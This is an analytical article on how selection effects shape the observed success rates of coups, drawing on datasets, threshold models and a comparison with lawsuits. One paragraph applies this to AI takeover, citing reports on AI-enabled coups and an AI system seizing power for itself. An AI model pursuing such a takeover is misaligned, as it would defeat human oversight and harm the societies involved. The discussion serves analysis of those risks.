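# Selection effects in the success rates of coups and uprisings

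## What does a coup success rate count?

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by people inside a state, most often soldiers, to remove whoever heads its government. Researchers have compiled lists of coups since the 1960s, partly to learn why coups happen and why some succeed and others fail. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), the political scientists Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier lists, checked the doubtful entries against news archives and counted 457 coup attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. The version of their data that runs to 2023 lists 491 attempts and 245 successes, again almost exactly half. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) also gives a total of more than 490 coups since 1950, but it takes that number from Powell and Thyne.

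Half of recorded coup attempts succeed, which is a high rate for something so dangerous. People who fail commonly go to prison or into exile, and some die. Political scientists call this figure the success rate, but it is more exactly an observed success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the number of recorded attempts. Taken at face value, it implies that a colonel considering a coup has an even chance of succeeding. Whether it reflects his actual chance depends on how cases enter the record.

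The average also combines rates that differ by region, period and country. Between 1950 and 2010, 51.5% of attempts succeeded in Africa, 48.3% in the Americas, 45.8% in the Middle East, 55.9% in Asia and a third in Europe, which had only twelve attempts. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. Rates differ far more between countries than between regions. In the version of the data that runs to 2023, nine of thirteen attempts succeeded in Haiti and none of thirteen in Venezuela.

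### What counts as an attempt

Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt if it is illegal and overt, aims to unseat the sitting chief executive, and is carried out by members of the military or another elite within the state. Each condition excludes events that a newspaper might loosely call coups. Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over poor food rations were mutineers, because they never challenged the prime minister. A Thai general who bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008 broke no law. Idi Amin's fall in 1979 does not qualify, because the Tanzanian army drove him out. Nobody has to die for an event to count, and most coup attempts are bloodless.

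Powell and Thyne included coups by civilian elites with the success rate in mind. Civilians in government often start a coup, and the army decides later whether to back it. A list restricted to military coups would tend to include the attempts the army joined and omit those it stayed out of, such as the failed attempt by Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia in 1962. Some older lists are even more selective. In the codebook to their data, Powell and Thyne note that three of their fourteen sources recorded only successful coups, so a success rate calculated from those three would be 100%.

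The word "overt" affects the rate more than the rest of the definition does. Powell and Thyne count an event only if somebody visibly moved to take power, and an allegation that surfaced later at a trial is not enough. They exclude plots, which are plans for an attempt that nobody has yet acted on openly, partly because large news organisations often don't report them, which makes them hard to code reliably. Governments also sometimes invent or exaggerate plots to justify emergency rule or the arrest of a rival faction. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot. The case is not in the data because nobody had tried to take over the government, and it is unclear whether anybody would have.

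These are good reasons for a dataset that has to be verifiable, but they mean it leaves out plots that the police break up, which are failures from the plotters' point of view. Powell and Thyne rejected roughly 810 entries from the older lists, 167 of them because there had been no overt challenge to the executive. If they had kept all 167 as failures, the success rate would have been 227 in 624, or about 36%. That figure is only illustrative, because governments made up some of those plots and the older lists surely missed many real ones.

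Coders have to judge when a plot becomes an attempt, and they sometimes get it wrong. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, which maintains another coup dataset, withdrew one version's data files because it had wrongly labelled a single event a "conspiracy".

Participants and governments can also dispute what kind of event took place. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to Niger's military ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, for several hours across the capital. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes the fighting as an apparent attempt to seize power. The regime called it a mutiny by renegade soldiers, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Angriffe im Niger* (2026), even though its own defence ministry reported that they had attacked the presidential palace. The label affects the success rate because a failed coup lowers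 it, while a mutiny that does not threaten the executive is not counted. On their data page, Powell and Thyne tentatively entered the event as a coup attempt and said that they would code its outcome within a week. They also announced larger updates that will lead to "substantial revisions", so the exact totals may soon change.

### What counts as a success

Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. They took this threshold from earlier researchers and concede that it is "somewhat arbitrary". They give the Soviet coup of August 1991 as an example of an awkward case. Its leaders deposed President Gorbachev for three days before the attempt collapsed. Powell and Thyne count it as a failure, which seems right, but a two-day threshold would have made it a success.

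Most cases are easier to classify. In December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had seized control, but the government regained it a day later. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* recounts how senior officers in Guinea-Bissau had deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló a week earlier, with more lasting effect.

Success could instead mean that the plotters got what they wanted. The political scientist Rosemary O'Kane counted a coup as successful if it installed a government of the conspirators' choosing. Powell and Thyne think this definition is stronger in theory but unworkable, because coders would have to know what the conspirators wanted, and coup leaders nearly always claim to be acting for freedom and democracy. For example, the officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 ended the old regime, then held elections and barred members of the military from running.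 It is hard to say whether they succeeded by O'Kane's criterion, because they did not replace the old regime with their own government.

The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research organisation, defines success more strictly. In *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015*, the codebook to its data, Marshall and Marshall (2016) require the new executive to exercise effective authority for at least a month. They also require a substantial change in the leadership and policies of the previous regime. They would therefore count a junta that fell in its third week as a failure, while Powell and Thyne would count it as a success. The two teams also differ on which events are coups. Powell and Thyne include the removals of the presidents of Honduras and Madagascar in 2009, which Marshall and Marshall classify as forced resignations rather than coups. Requiring a longer hold on power can only reduce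 the number of successes within a fixed set of attempts, but because the two sets differ, adjusting the number of days is not enough to convert one team's rate into the other's.

Whether a takeover must last a week or a month to count as a success matters only for those that collapse between those two points. The success rate can depend much more on which events are included in the denominator.

### From motive to outcome

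An attempt comes late in a sequence. First, someone has a motive to remove the government. At some point an opportunity arises, meaning an occasion on which that person could make an attempt, whether or not they do. They may then recruit others and form a plot. The plot may lead to an attempt, which succeeds or fails.

Most people who want a ruler gone never plot against him. Some plotters give up because a key regiment will not join or because their chances look too poor, and the security services catch others before they can act. The observed success rate leaves out all of these cases and measures only how often people succeeded once they had acted openly.

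Marshall and Marshall try to cover plots as well as attempts. Their data have separate codes for successful coups, failed attempts, thwarted plots reported by officials, and alleged plots, which usually rest on less formal legal procedure. They are confident that their list of successes is complete, but they call their coverage of failed attempts good and their coverage of plots more questionable. So the further a plot got, the more likely it is to appear in the data.

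This can create a selection effect, a distortion that arises when something related to the outcome filters which cases an observer sees. Driving tests are an everyday example. Suppose half the candidates at a test centre pass. That rate is accurate for the candidates, but it is a poor guide to how other people would do, such as someone who has never had a lesson, because most candidates have practised and many have waited until an instructor thought they were ready.

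Filtering out plots before they become attempts distorts the success rate only when the filter is related to the chance of winning. This happens when plotters hold back until their odds look good enough, and it would also happen if security services found clumsy conspiracies more easily than careful ones. Either filter would leave attempts with better prospects than the plots or opportunities they came from. If the police caught plots purely by luck, stopping strong and weak ones equally often, there would be fewer attempts, but their success rate would be a fair estimate of how the other plots would have done.

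### Three denominators

A coup success rate can be the number of successes divided by the number of opportunities, plots or attempts. The table compares these three rates using invented figures, in which 1,000 opportunities lead to 100 plots, 40 attempts and 20 successes.

| Rate | Successes divided by | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | overt moves to unseat the government | 20 of 40, or 50% |
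| Success per plot | plans to make such a move, including abandoned and thwarted ones | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Success per opportunity | occasions on which someone with a motive could have tried | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |

Only the success rate per attempt can be calculated directly from the published data, and it is about half (245 of 491 attempts). Nobody has a full count of plots, for the reasons that led Powell and Thyne to leave them out, and nobody has a list of opportunities. Researchers commonly use the country-year instead, which is one country observed for one year. There have been more than 12,000 country-years since 1950, so there were about four attempts and two successes per 100 country-years.

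The 4% is the number of attempts per hundred country-years. It slightly overstates the share of years with any attempt, because some countries had several in a single year; the codebook's yearly file has room for up to four. A country-year is also a crude measure of opportunity, since a stable democracy may go decades without a realistic occasion for a coup, while under a quarrelling junta several officers may have one every month.

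People who use coup data for forecasting soon run into this problem. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site, the forecaster efosong agreed with other commenters on a base rate of about 40 to 50% for a question covering the six months from September 2024. A base rate is how often something occurred in past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. efosong calculated it with a Poisson approximation, a standard way to turn an average frequency of events into a probability for a given period. The result is close to the familiar success rate, but it is the probability that something happens within six months, not the share of attempts that succeed. Other commenters had linked to sources that seemed to rest on Powell and Thyne's work, which counts 104 successful coups in Africa since 1960. efosong pointed out that the question had no seven-day condition, so those successes did not quite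 match the events to be forecast, and proposed another source of data.

The colonel wants to know the latent odds, which none of the three rates measures. These are the chances that an attempt would succeed at a given opportunity, including the opportunities that nobody takes. Success per opportunity may understate them because it counts every unused opportunity as a failure, when some attempts might have succeeded. In the invented example, suppose that attempts at the 960 unused opportunities would have succeeded one time in ten. That would have added 96 successes to the 20 real ones, and the average latent odds would be 116 in 1,000, or about 12%, far below the 50% in the first row of the table and well above the 2% in the last. The 10% is a guess about attempts that never happened, so a better count of actual coups cannot replace it.

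The problem matters for artificial intelligence because some writers already reason from coups to seizures of power that involve AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to take over a state, argues that control of a fraction of the armed forces might suffice, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI-enabled coups*, holds that the threat models "largely translate like-for-like" to AI takeover, in which an AI system seizes power for itself. Anyone who accepts that parallel may take the 50% success rate of coups as a base rate for AI takeover. At best, that figure estimates the chance of success for an AI system that has already tried to take power. It does not measure the latent odds, which are the chance that a particular system would succeed if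 it tried, or the chance that one will take power in a given year, which also depends on how often such systems would try.

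## Why do about half of coup attempts succeed?

Plotters can usually choose when to act, and few will risk prison or death at hopeless odds. Economists and political scientists model that choice by comparing what a plotter expects from an attempt with what he expects from holding back. Plotters who make this comparison pass up bad opportunities, which explains how half of all attempts could succeed even if most opportunities were nearly hopeless. It is harder to explain why the rate is about half rather than, say, a third or four fifths.

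### The lowest odds worth taking

Take the plotter's present situation, the status quo, as zero and measure everything else against it. Let B be his gain if an attempt succeeds and C his loss if it fails. Let W be the value of waiting, meaning what he expects if he holds back for now. W is positive if he can look forward to a promotion or a better opportunity, and negative if he expects the ruler to get rid of him. If his chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pB − (1 − p)C to him on average, and he prefers it to waiting when

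pB − (1 − p)C > W.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + C) > C + W, so he makes the attempt when his chance of success exceeds

t = (C + W) / (B + C).

This t is his threshold, the lowest chance of success at which he will act.

Suppose failure would hurt a plotter three times as much as success would help him, so that B = 1 and C = 3. An officer who expects nothing to change if he waits has W = 0 and needs a 75% chance of success. A deputy who will probably inherit the presidency in a few years has more to lose by acting now. If waiting is worth 0.6 to him, he needs a 90% chance. A colonel who expects a purge, in which the ruler dismisses, arrests or kills suspected rivals, might have W = −2 and would act at any chance above 25%.

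The colonel need not be reckless to attempt a coup. He already loses 2 by doing nothing, so failure would leave him only 1 worse off than waiting, while success would leave him 3 better off. If waiting were as bad as failure, he would act at any odds. Someone who expects to get everything he wants by waiting will never attempt a coup.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo 2026) uses the same calculation with W set to zero, but applies it to the decision to join an attempt. Each person in the model joins if he puts the attempt's chance of success above C/(B + C). Whether an attempt takes place at all depends only on whether success would benefit the participants, so in this model poor odds can make an attempt fail but can't prevent it from starting.

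### Marginal and average attempts

The threshold is the lowest chance of success at which plotters will attempt a coup. The success rate is an average over all attempts, including those with much better odds, so it can be well above the threshold. Suppose plotters with a threshold of 40% get three opportunities, with odds of 10%, 45% and 75%. They pass up the first and take the other two, and on average 60% of their attempts succeed.

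How far the average lies above the threshold depends on how latent odds vary between opportunities. Nobody has measured this, but a simple family of distributions gives a feel for it. Suppose latent odds have the density

k(1 − p)^(k − 1), for p between 0 and 1.

A density describes how common each value is relative to the others. At k = 1 all odds are equally common, and as k rises, more and more opportunities crowd towards zero. If all plotters know their odds and share the threshold t, three results follow:

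- The mean latent odds are 1/(k + 1).
- Plotters take a share (1 − t)^k of their opportunities.
- The mean odds of the attempts they make are (1 + kt)/(k + 1).

The formula for attempts can be rewritten as t + (1 − t)/(k + 1). The part of the distribution above the threshold t has the same shape as the whole, compressed into the range from t to 1. The average chance of success among attempts is therefore above t by 1/(k + 1) of that range.

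The table uses a threshold of 0.375. Plotters would have this threshold if the gain from success were five thirds of the loss from failure and waiting had a value of zero. They would also have it if the loss from failure were three times the gain from success and they expected a fairly severe purge if they waited (W = −1.5).

| k | Mean latent odds | Share of opportunities taken | Success per attempt |
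|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 69% |
| 4 | 20% | 15.3% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 1.5% | 44% |
| 19 | 5% | 0.01% | 41% |

When k rises from 4 to 9, mean latent odds halve. Attempts become about ten times rarer, but the share that succeed falls only from 50% to 44%. Someone looking only at the success rate would barely notice that governments had become twice as hard to overthrow. The rate never drops below the threshold of 37.5%, however far latent odds fall, because nobody in the model acts at worse odds than that.

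Changing the threshold has a much larger effect. If k stays at 4 and the threshold doubles to 0.75, the success rate rises from 50% to 80%. In this family, an observer can therefore learn more from the success rate about the odds plotters demand than about the odds they typically face. The success rate still depends partly on those typical odds, since it falls by about six percentage points when mean latent odds fall by ten.

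### Acting at the first acceptable moment

In *When Coups Win* (2026), the economist Francesco Capozza argues for a stronger version of this idea. Capozza writes that coups are "launched, not drawn". Plotters watch their prospects and act as soon as these justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore measures only the plotters' ratio of risk to reward and nothing about the regimes they attack. In Capozza's view, this is why the rate is near one half and has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer.

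The timing matters because it removes the gap between the marginal and the average attempt. In the table, each opportunity has its own odds of success, and some are far above the threshold. If a single conspiracy's odds instead change gradually, and the plotters act as soon as the odds reach the threshold, every attempt takes place near the threshold and the average attempt has about the same odds as the marginal one.

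Suppose a conspiracy starts with odds of 10%, which move up or down by one percentage point each week with equal probability. The plotters strike if the odds reach 50% and give up if they reach zero. One in five such conspiracies will lead to an attempt, and half of those attempts will succeed. If the government becomes stronger, so that conspiracies start at 5%, only one in ten will lead to an attempt. This halves the number of attempts, but their success rate is still 50%.

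A plot's odds of success sometimes jump. If the president flies abroad or a loyal regiment leaves for the border, a plot with a 30% chance on Monday may have a 70% chance on Tuesday. Plotters with a threshold of 50% would then act at 70%, and the average success rate would again rise above the threshold. Capozza's result therefore depends on odds that move smoothly and on plotters who can act at short notice and judge their odds correctly. Whether they judge them correctly has to be checked against evidence about real plotters.

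"The first acceptable moment" also has to account for the value of waiting. If the odds are likely to improve next month, waiting is worth more today, so W and the threshold are both higher. The success rate then measures the ratio (C + W)/(B − W), which is the extra loss from failing divided by the extra gain from succeeding, both compared with waiting. A success rate of one half means this ratio is 1, but many combinations of B, C and W give that result. For example, comfortable officers facing mild punishment could have the same success rate as frightened officers facing execution.

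Capozza also claims that the success rate is highest for the actors with the least firepower. Selection may help explain this pattern, which would be puzzling if attempts were a random sample of opportunities, since weapons presumably help. If plotters choose their moment, poorly armed ones will act only when something else makes up for their weakness. This alone would make their success rate equal to that of well-armed plotters who require the same odds before acting. For their rate to be higher, they would also have to require better odds, perhaps because they expect worse punishment or have less reason to hurry.

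The same model applies to coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to make a coup harder. Capozza concludes that indiscriminate terror topples regimes while selective terror protects them, and the threshold rule suggests why. If a ruler kills officers largely at random, even a loyal officer has a negative value of waiting and will join a coup with a lower chance of success. If he punishes only the disloyal, an officer can stay safe by staying loyal. The plotters' reputation for savagery also matters, since undecided officers may hurry to join for fear of being purged if they back the losing side. But if the plotters seem too savage, these officers would not want to live under their junta and so have no reason to help.

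### Are the stakes equal?

The figure of one half has to come from the stakes, because neither the formula nor the timing argument singles it out. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* (Zhu 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, starts from the threshold rule without a value of waiting, so a coup is worth attempting when pB exceeds (1 − p)C. Zhu proposes treating B, the gain from taking over a country, and C, the loss of one's freedom or family, as roughly equal because both are enormous and hard to measure. B and C then cancel out, and plotters should act when their chance of success is above 50%.

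The observed success rate of 49.9% is slightly too low for a 50% threshold, despite being so close to it. If 50% is the minimum chance of success at which plotters act, and the odds vary between opportunities, the average attempt should have a better than 50% chance. With this threshold, the family of distributions above gives a success rate of 60% when k = 4 and 55% when k = 9. Sampling error for 491 attempts is only about four percentage points either way, so neither figure fits the observed rate.

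The predicted rate falls to 52.5%, within sampling error, if mean latent odds are as low as 5%. But plotters would then take only about one opportunity in 524,000. The 491 attempts in the data would imply more than 250 million opportunities, far too many for any ordinary meaning of the word. A differently shaped distribution could avoid this problem if it put very few opportunities well above 50%.

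Zhu anticipates part of the difficulty. The observed success rate is an average, which need not match the probabilities plotters expected, and some plotters may be irrational or acting to save themselves. These qualifications are sensible, but they weaken the match between theory and data. If overconfident and desperate plotters can lower the average by an unknown amount, a success rate of 45% or 55% would fit the theory about as well as 50%.

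Plotters who act to save themselves also fit the threshold rule. When Idi Amin overthrew President Obote of Uganda in 1971, Obote was trying to remove him from his military command. An officer in that position has a negative value of waiting, so he should accept a lower chance of success even if B and C are equal. If B and C are both 1 and W is −0.25, the threshold is 37.5%, which gave a success rate of 50% in the table.

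The assumption that B and C are equal is hard to defend. Not knowing which is larger is a poor reason to think they are the same size. The threshold is 67% if failure is twice as bad as success is good, and 33% if success is twice as good as failure is bad. The stakes also differ from one plotter to another. A general who expects to become president has more to gain than the captain who drives the lead tank, though both may be executed if the coup fails.

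### A comparison with lawsuits

Legal scholars have argued for forty years about a similar success rate in trials. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) predicted that plaintiffs would tend to win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the legal standard. Most disputes settle out of court, so trials, like coup attempts, are a selected sample.

Klerman and Lee describe the model in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*. Each dispute is a point on a line, and so is the legal standard. In a negligence case, for example, the dispute's position depends on how careless the defendant was, and the plaintiff wins if that point is at or beyond the standard. Both sides know the standard, but each sees the facts of the case with some random error. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of his chance of winning is sufficiently higher than the defendant's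 estimate of that chance. Otherwise they can agree on a settlement that saves both of them the cost of a trial.

Disagreements this large arise mainly in close cases. Suppose the two sides' estimates of the facts differ by one standard deviation of the error. If the plaintiff's estimate lies exactly on the standard, he puts his chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%. If the plaintiff's estimate lies two standard deviations on the losing side, their figures are about 2% and 0.1%, so they nearly agree. The two sides therefore settle lopsided cases and take close ones to trial. As both sides get better at judging the facts, the cases that go to trial cluster around the standard, and plaintiffs win about half of them.

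Settlements remove both the disputes that the plaintiff would surely lose and those he would surely win, whereas a plotter's threshold removes only the attempts that would probably fail. The threshold raises the success rate above the mean latent odds, but it doesn't pull the rate towards 50%. In the family of distributions above, the success rate approaches t as attempts become rare, and t can take any value.

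Coups can also have something like a settlement: a ruler who sees that his army has deserted him may resign before anyone moves against him. Powell and Thyne would not count this as a coup attempt if the pressure on him was legal. If enough doomed rulers leave this way, the record loses some near-certain successes as well as the near-certain failures, and fighting breaks out mainly when both sides think they can win. That would help explain why the success rate is near one half, but the explanation is only an analogy, and testing it would require counting the resignations.

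Even in the courts, a 50% win rate depends on special conditions. Priest and Klein expected it only if the two sides had equal amounts at stake, and they predicted that plaintiffs would win less than half the time if defendants had more to lose. Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, showed that a simple and widely used model of litigation allows any win rate. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that under Priest and Klein's assumptions, win rates approach 50% as both sides' errors shrink towards zero. When the errors are larger, selection does not always bring the rate closer to 50%.

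The evidence from real trials is mixed. *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, by Chang and Hubbard, describes earlier tests of the model as giving it qualified support. Klerman and Lee call the support for the 50% prediction modest, but find much stronger support for the more basic claim that trials are not a random sample of disputes.

If some coups are attempted at better odds than the threshold, the success rate also reflects how strong governments are, though only weakly. Capozza's claim that we can learn nothing about regimes from this rate holds exactly only if every attempt happens right at the threshold. Priest and Klein also believed that we can learn nothing about the law or the quality of the underlying cases from win rates at trial, which Lee and Klerman report is generally false, even in Priest and Klein's own model.

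### Fewer attempts, similar success

If plotters wait for acceptable odds, stronger governments should face far fewer coups, but the remaining attempts should succeed about as often as before. The history since 1950 fits this pattern fairly well. Powell and Thyne found that attempts peaked in the mid-1960s, with smaller peaks in the mid-1970s and early 1990s, and declined overall. The success rate, by contrast, was high around 1970 and again around 1980, declined until the turn of the century, and rose from 2003.

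The table divides their record into three periods. The figures for 2011 to 2023 are the 2023 version's totals minus the 2010 version's, so they could be wrong if anyone revised the counts for earlier years between versions.

| Period | Attempts | Attempts per year | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2002 | 439 | 8.3 | 215 | 49% |
| 2003–2010 | 18 | 2.3 | 12 | 67% |
| 2011–2023 | 34 | 2.6 | 18 | 53% |

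The 12 successes in 18 attempts are weak evidence that the success rate rose. If every attempt had an even chance, 12 or more of 18 would succeed about 12% of the time. Powell and Thyne also picked 2003 as the starting point because the rate rose then, which makes a high figure more likely. Over the following thirteen years, the rate was back near one half. At least three more attempts followed in 2025 and 2026, in Guinea-Bissau, Benin and Niger. Only the one in Guinea-Bissau brought down a government, but these attempts are too few to change the conclusion.

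From 2003 to 2023, there were about 70% fewer attempts per year than before, and 30 of 52 succeeded, or 58%. This is consistent with plotters waiting for acceptable odds, but other explanations fit too. Suppose that before 2003 plotters acted only when their odds of success were at least 37.5%, and that mean latent odds were 20%, which gives a success rate of 50%. If governments then became stronger and mean latent odds fell to about 13%, attempts would fall by 70% and the success rate would fall to 46%. If plotters instead became choosier, perhaps because they had more to lose, a threshold of about 54% would reduce attempts by the same amount and raise the success rate to 63%. If fewer people wanted to overthrow their governments, the success rate would stay at 50%.

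With only 52 attempts, the uncertainty around the 58% success rate runs from about 44% to 71%, so the data cannot rule out any of these explanations. Telling them apart would require knowing how many opportunities arose and how good they were.

Baker and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by fitting a statistical model to the Cline Center's coup data, arranged by country and year from 1950 to 2021. In the version that includes only a time trend, the estimated chance of an attempt in a given country and year falls from about 10% to about 6%. The trend in regime strength is too small to distinguish from zero. Taken literally, these estimates mean that coups became rarer because they became less attractive, not because governments became harder to overthrow.

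But the result depends on Baker and colleagues' assumption that poor odds do not deter anyone from starting a coup. If that is true, stronger regimes should lead to more failed attempts, so the absence of a rise in failures suggests that regimes did not get stronger. If plotters instead wait for acceptable odds, stronger regimes will mostly lead to fewer attempts, which would appear in the model as a loss of interest in staging coups. When they also control for income, economic growth, political institutions and other differences between countries, Baker and colleagues find in most versions of the model that regimes got stronger over time.

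The same pattern appears across types of regime. According to Zhu, military regimes account for 5.6% of country-years but more than 22% of coups. Regimes run by a dominant party account for 22.6% of country-years and 16.7% of coups. Attempts are therefore about five times as frequent under military rule as under party rule, but roughly half succeed under both. Military and party rulers are probably not equally easy to overthrow, so plotters seem to adjust how often they try.

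### A coincidence of averaging?

The success rate of about one half may not need a special explanation, because it may just be an average of high and low rates for different kinds of coup. The Cline Center data give this view some support. Baker and colleagues divided coups into those with broad popular support, those that were narrow conspiracies, and everything else. Popular coups succeeded in 71 of 82 cases, conspiratorial ones in none of 198, and the remaining 559 had a success rate of 55%. The combined rate for the three groups was 45%.

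These groups may exaggerate the real differences. All 198 attempts classed as conspiracies failed, probably partly because of how coders use the label, since people may be more inclined to call a coup a conspiracy if it failed. Popular support can likewise be a result of success, if crowds come out once the coup has succeeded. This would help reconcile the figures with Capozza's claim that sheer numbers don't improve a coup's chances. Still, leaving out the conspiracies raises the overall success rate from 45% to 59%, so the average clearly depends on the mix of attempts counted.

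Comparing countries is a better test, because a coup's outcome can't affect which country it is counted under. If the overall success rate of about one half were an average of very different national rates, the rates in countries with many attempts should differ by much more than chance would produce. Venezuela does stand out, with thirteen failures in thirteen attempts. Even if each attempt had only a 25% chance of success, the probability of thirteen straight failures would be about 1 in 42. Venezuela's plotters may have misjudged their odds or felt that they had to act.

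Ten other countries near the top of the list have much more similar success rates, ranging from 4 in 12 attempts in Iraq to 9 in 13 in Haiti. The other eight are Argentina, Bolivia, Sudan, Syria, Thailand, Ecuador, Burundi and Guatemala. The rates differ by about as much as they would if every attempt had been a coin toss, according to a chi-squared test, which compares the spread of a set of results with the spread expected from chance alone. The same is true of the five world regions.

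With ten to twenty-three attempts per country, the test could easily miss real differences of about ten percentage points between countries. It still counts against the idea that the overall success rate of about one half comes from combining countries where coups nearly always succeed with countries where they nearly always fail, though Venezuela is an exception.

Similar success rates across countries also don't quite fit the threshold explanation, because thresholds, and therefore success rates, should vary with the stakes. Attempts should succeed more often where governments shoot failed plotters than where they send them into comfortable exile, and less often when the officers involved expect a purge than when their jobs are safe. If success rates are close to one half almost everywhere, then either the stakes balance out in a similar way in very different countries, or plotters respond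 to them less than the formula assumes.

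## Which plots and failures never enter the record?

Researchers compile lists of coups mostly from news reports and from one another's lists. A success rate near one half in many countries could therefore partly reflect which events reached the news. A successful coup changes who governs, so compilers rarely miss it. A failed one may be over before a foreign reporter hears of it, and a plot may leave no trace except an unexplained arrest. If compilers miss failures more often than successes, the observed success rate is too high.

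### Entries that Powell and Thyne rejected

Powell and Thyne reviewed 882 doubtful entries from the older lists and could confirm only 73. Of the entries they rejected, 167 involved no overt move against the executive, 171 showed no evidence of any anti-regime activity, and 153 were rebel or insurgent fighting. The rest included street protests, legal changes of government and presidents who had seized extra powers.

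They left out plots partly because governments sometimes invent them. They quote the scholar Harvey Kebschull, who warned that a plot could be "deliberately contrived nonsense" that helps a regime impose emergency rule or suppress a particular group.

Some of the 171 entries without evidence may have been real coups that failed. Powell and Thyne think a handful were clerical errors, such as a wrong country or year, but suspect that others came from compilers with better sources than theirs. Edward Luttwak, who wrote a practical handbook on coups, probably relied on his own experience of foreign policy, and about a quarter of his rejected entries are among the 171.

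Counting the 167 cases without an overt attempt as failures gives a success rate of about 36%. Counting the 171 cases as failures too lowers it to 29% (227 of 795), but this treats every clerical error as a real failure.

Powell and Thyne checked whether the entries they could not confirm were more common in some regions or periods than in others. If thin news coverage had hidden real coups from them, the share of unconfirmed entries should have been higher in places with few Western reporters. It was somewhat higher there, but the regional differences and the trend over time could easily have arisen by chance.

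Powell later helped to point out a flaw in this test. Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) explain in *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups* that the older compilers had probably used much the same sources as Powell and Thyne. If no Western newspaper reported a failed coup, it would be missing from both the old lists and the new one, so it would never show up as an unconfirmed entry. The range of sources was narrow, with the New York Times accounting for 77% of those that Powell and Thyne cite, partly because they preferred it as the easiest for readers to obtain.

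### Datasets that keep plots

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes plots but classifies them separately, as conspiracies. Version 2.2.2 of its data, released in February 2026, covers 1945 to early 2026. It contains 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups that failed and 281 conspiracies. Counting the conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate from 53.6% to 40.7%.

The Cline Center defines a conspiracy as a plot discovered and disrupted in the planning stages, which is almost certainly why none of the conspiracies in Baker and colleagues' sample succeeded. The sample's success rate without conspiracies, 59%, is the better figure to compare with Powell and Thyne's 50%. The comparison is still rough because the Cline Center defines coups more broadly, including some by rebels and some by rulers against their own constitutions. Its list has nearly twice as many successes as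 Powell and Thyne's.

An earlier version of the Cline Center's data, 2.1.3, ran to the end of 2023 and had exactly 1,000 events. The table compares the two versions.

| | Version 2.1.3 | Version 2.2.2 | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized coups | 443 | 472 | 29 (7%) |
| Attempted coups that failed | 352 | 408 | 56 (16%) |
| Conspiracies | 205 | 281 | 76 (37%) |
| Success rate without conspiracies | 55.7% | 53.6% | |
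| Success rate with conspiracies | 44.3% | 40.7% | |

At least 113 of the 161 additional events, or 70%, are older events that the earlier version lacked. According to the Cline Center's release notes, 66 came from the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, and 47 came from Colpus, a coup dataset that Chin, Carter and Wright published in 2021. The other 48 additions came from the Cline Center's annual reviews, which look for new coups.

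Only 34% of the added attempts succeeded (29 of 85), compared with 56% of those already in the data. These are net figures, and corrections to existing entries may have moved a few events between categories. But the events that compilers add late are mostly failures and plots, as one would expect if the news covers successes better. Some of the 66 may also have been added because the Cline Center uses a broader definition, not because anyone found new evidence.

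The Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event. This keeps out errors, but it probably also excludes more failures than successes, since an obscure failure is more likely to have only one source. Coders can also change the success rate by reclassifying events. In version 2.1.3, the Cline Center reclassified an attempted coup in Brazil in December 2022 as a conspiracy. With one fewer failed attempt, the success rate per attempt rose, but the rate that includes conspiracies did not change.

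Marshall and Marshall also record thwarted and alleged plots, in separate categories, but their coverage is weakest for these. They warn that authorities often use alleged plots to justify repressing opposition leaders. Counting every listed plot as a failure would therefore include some that never existed and still miss many real ones.

### Invented and disputed plots

Saddam Hussein used allegations of a plot to purge his rivals in Iraq's ruling Ba'ath party in 1979. In Turkey, courts convicted more than 300 officers over an alleged plot known as Sledgehammer, which many people now see as part of the governing party's effort to weaken the military. Ben Hammou and colleagues note that observers seriously doubted both sets of allegations. A dataset that counted these cases would add failures for plots that may never have existed.

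A ruler's response can help distinguish real plots from invented ones. After the Saudi authorities discovered a plot by air force officers in November 1962, King Saud grounded the entire air force and ordered the batteries removed from the royal guard's tanks. A ruler who invents a plot to justify arresting his opponents has little reason to disable his own defences, so these orders suggest that the king, at least, believed in the danger.

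An alleged coup in Syria in August 1968 is harder to judge. Powell and Thyne included it as an attempt led by the officer Ahmad Suwaydani. The Colpus researchers classed it as a plot because the only reports they found appeared more than a week later in one Lebanese newspaper, al-Nahar. The newspaper's politics also differed greatly from those of Syria's leaders, so the researchers had reason to suspect that its reports were slanted.

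Ben Hammou and colleagues found much more evidence. Another newspaper, al-Hayat, had described fighting between army units in Aleppo on 14 and 15 August. Le Monde and the BBC reportedly covered the event within its first week, and a Syrian colonel accused Suwaydani in an interview with the Egyptian press. Leading historians of Syria also treat it as a real attempt. Al-Nahar's bias does not explain its story well either, because the story helped the government the newspaper would have wanted to undermine.

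Suwaydani's role is less certain. Several sources suggest he had already fled to Lebanon because he feared arrest. The colonel's accusation may have been true, or the government may have used somebody else's coup as an excuse to arrest Suwaydani. The government caught him in July 1969 and kept him in prison for nearly 25 years.

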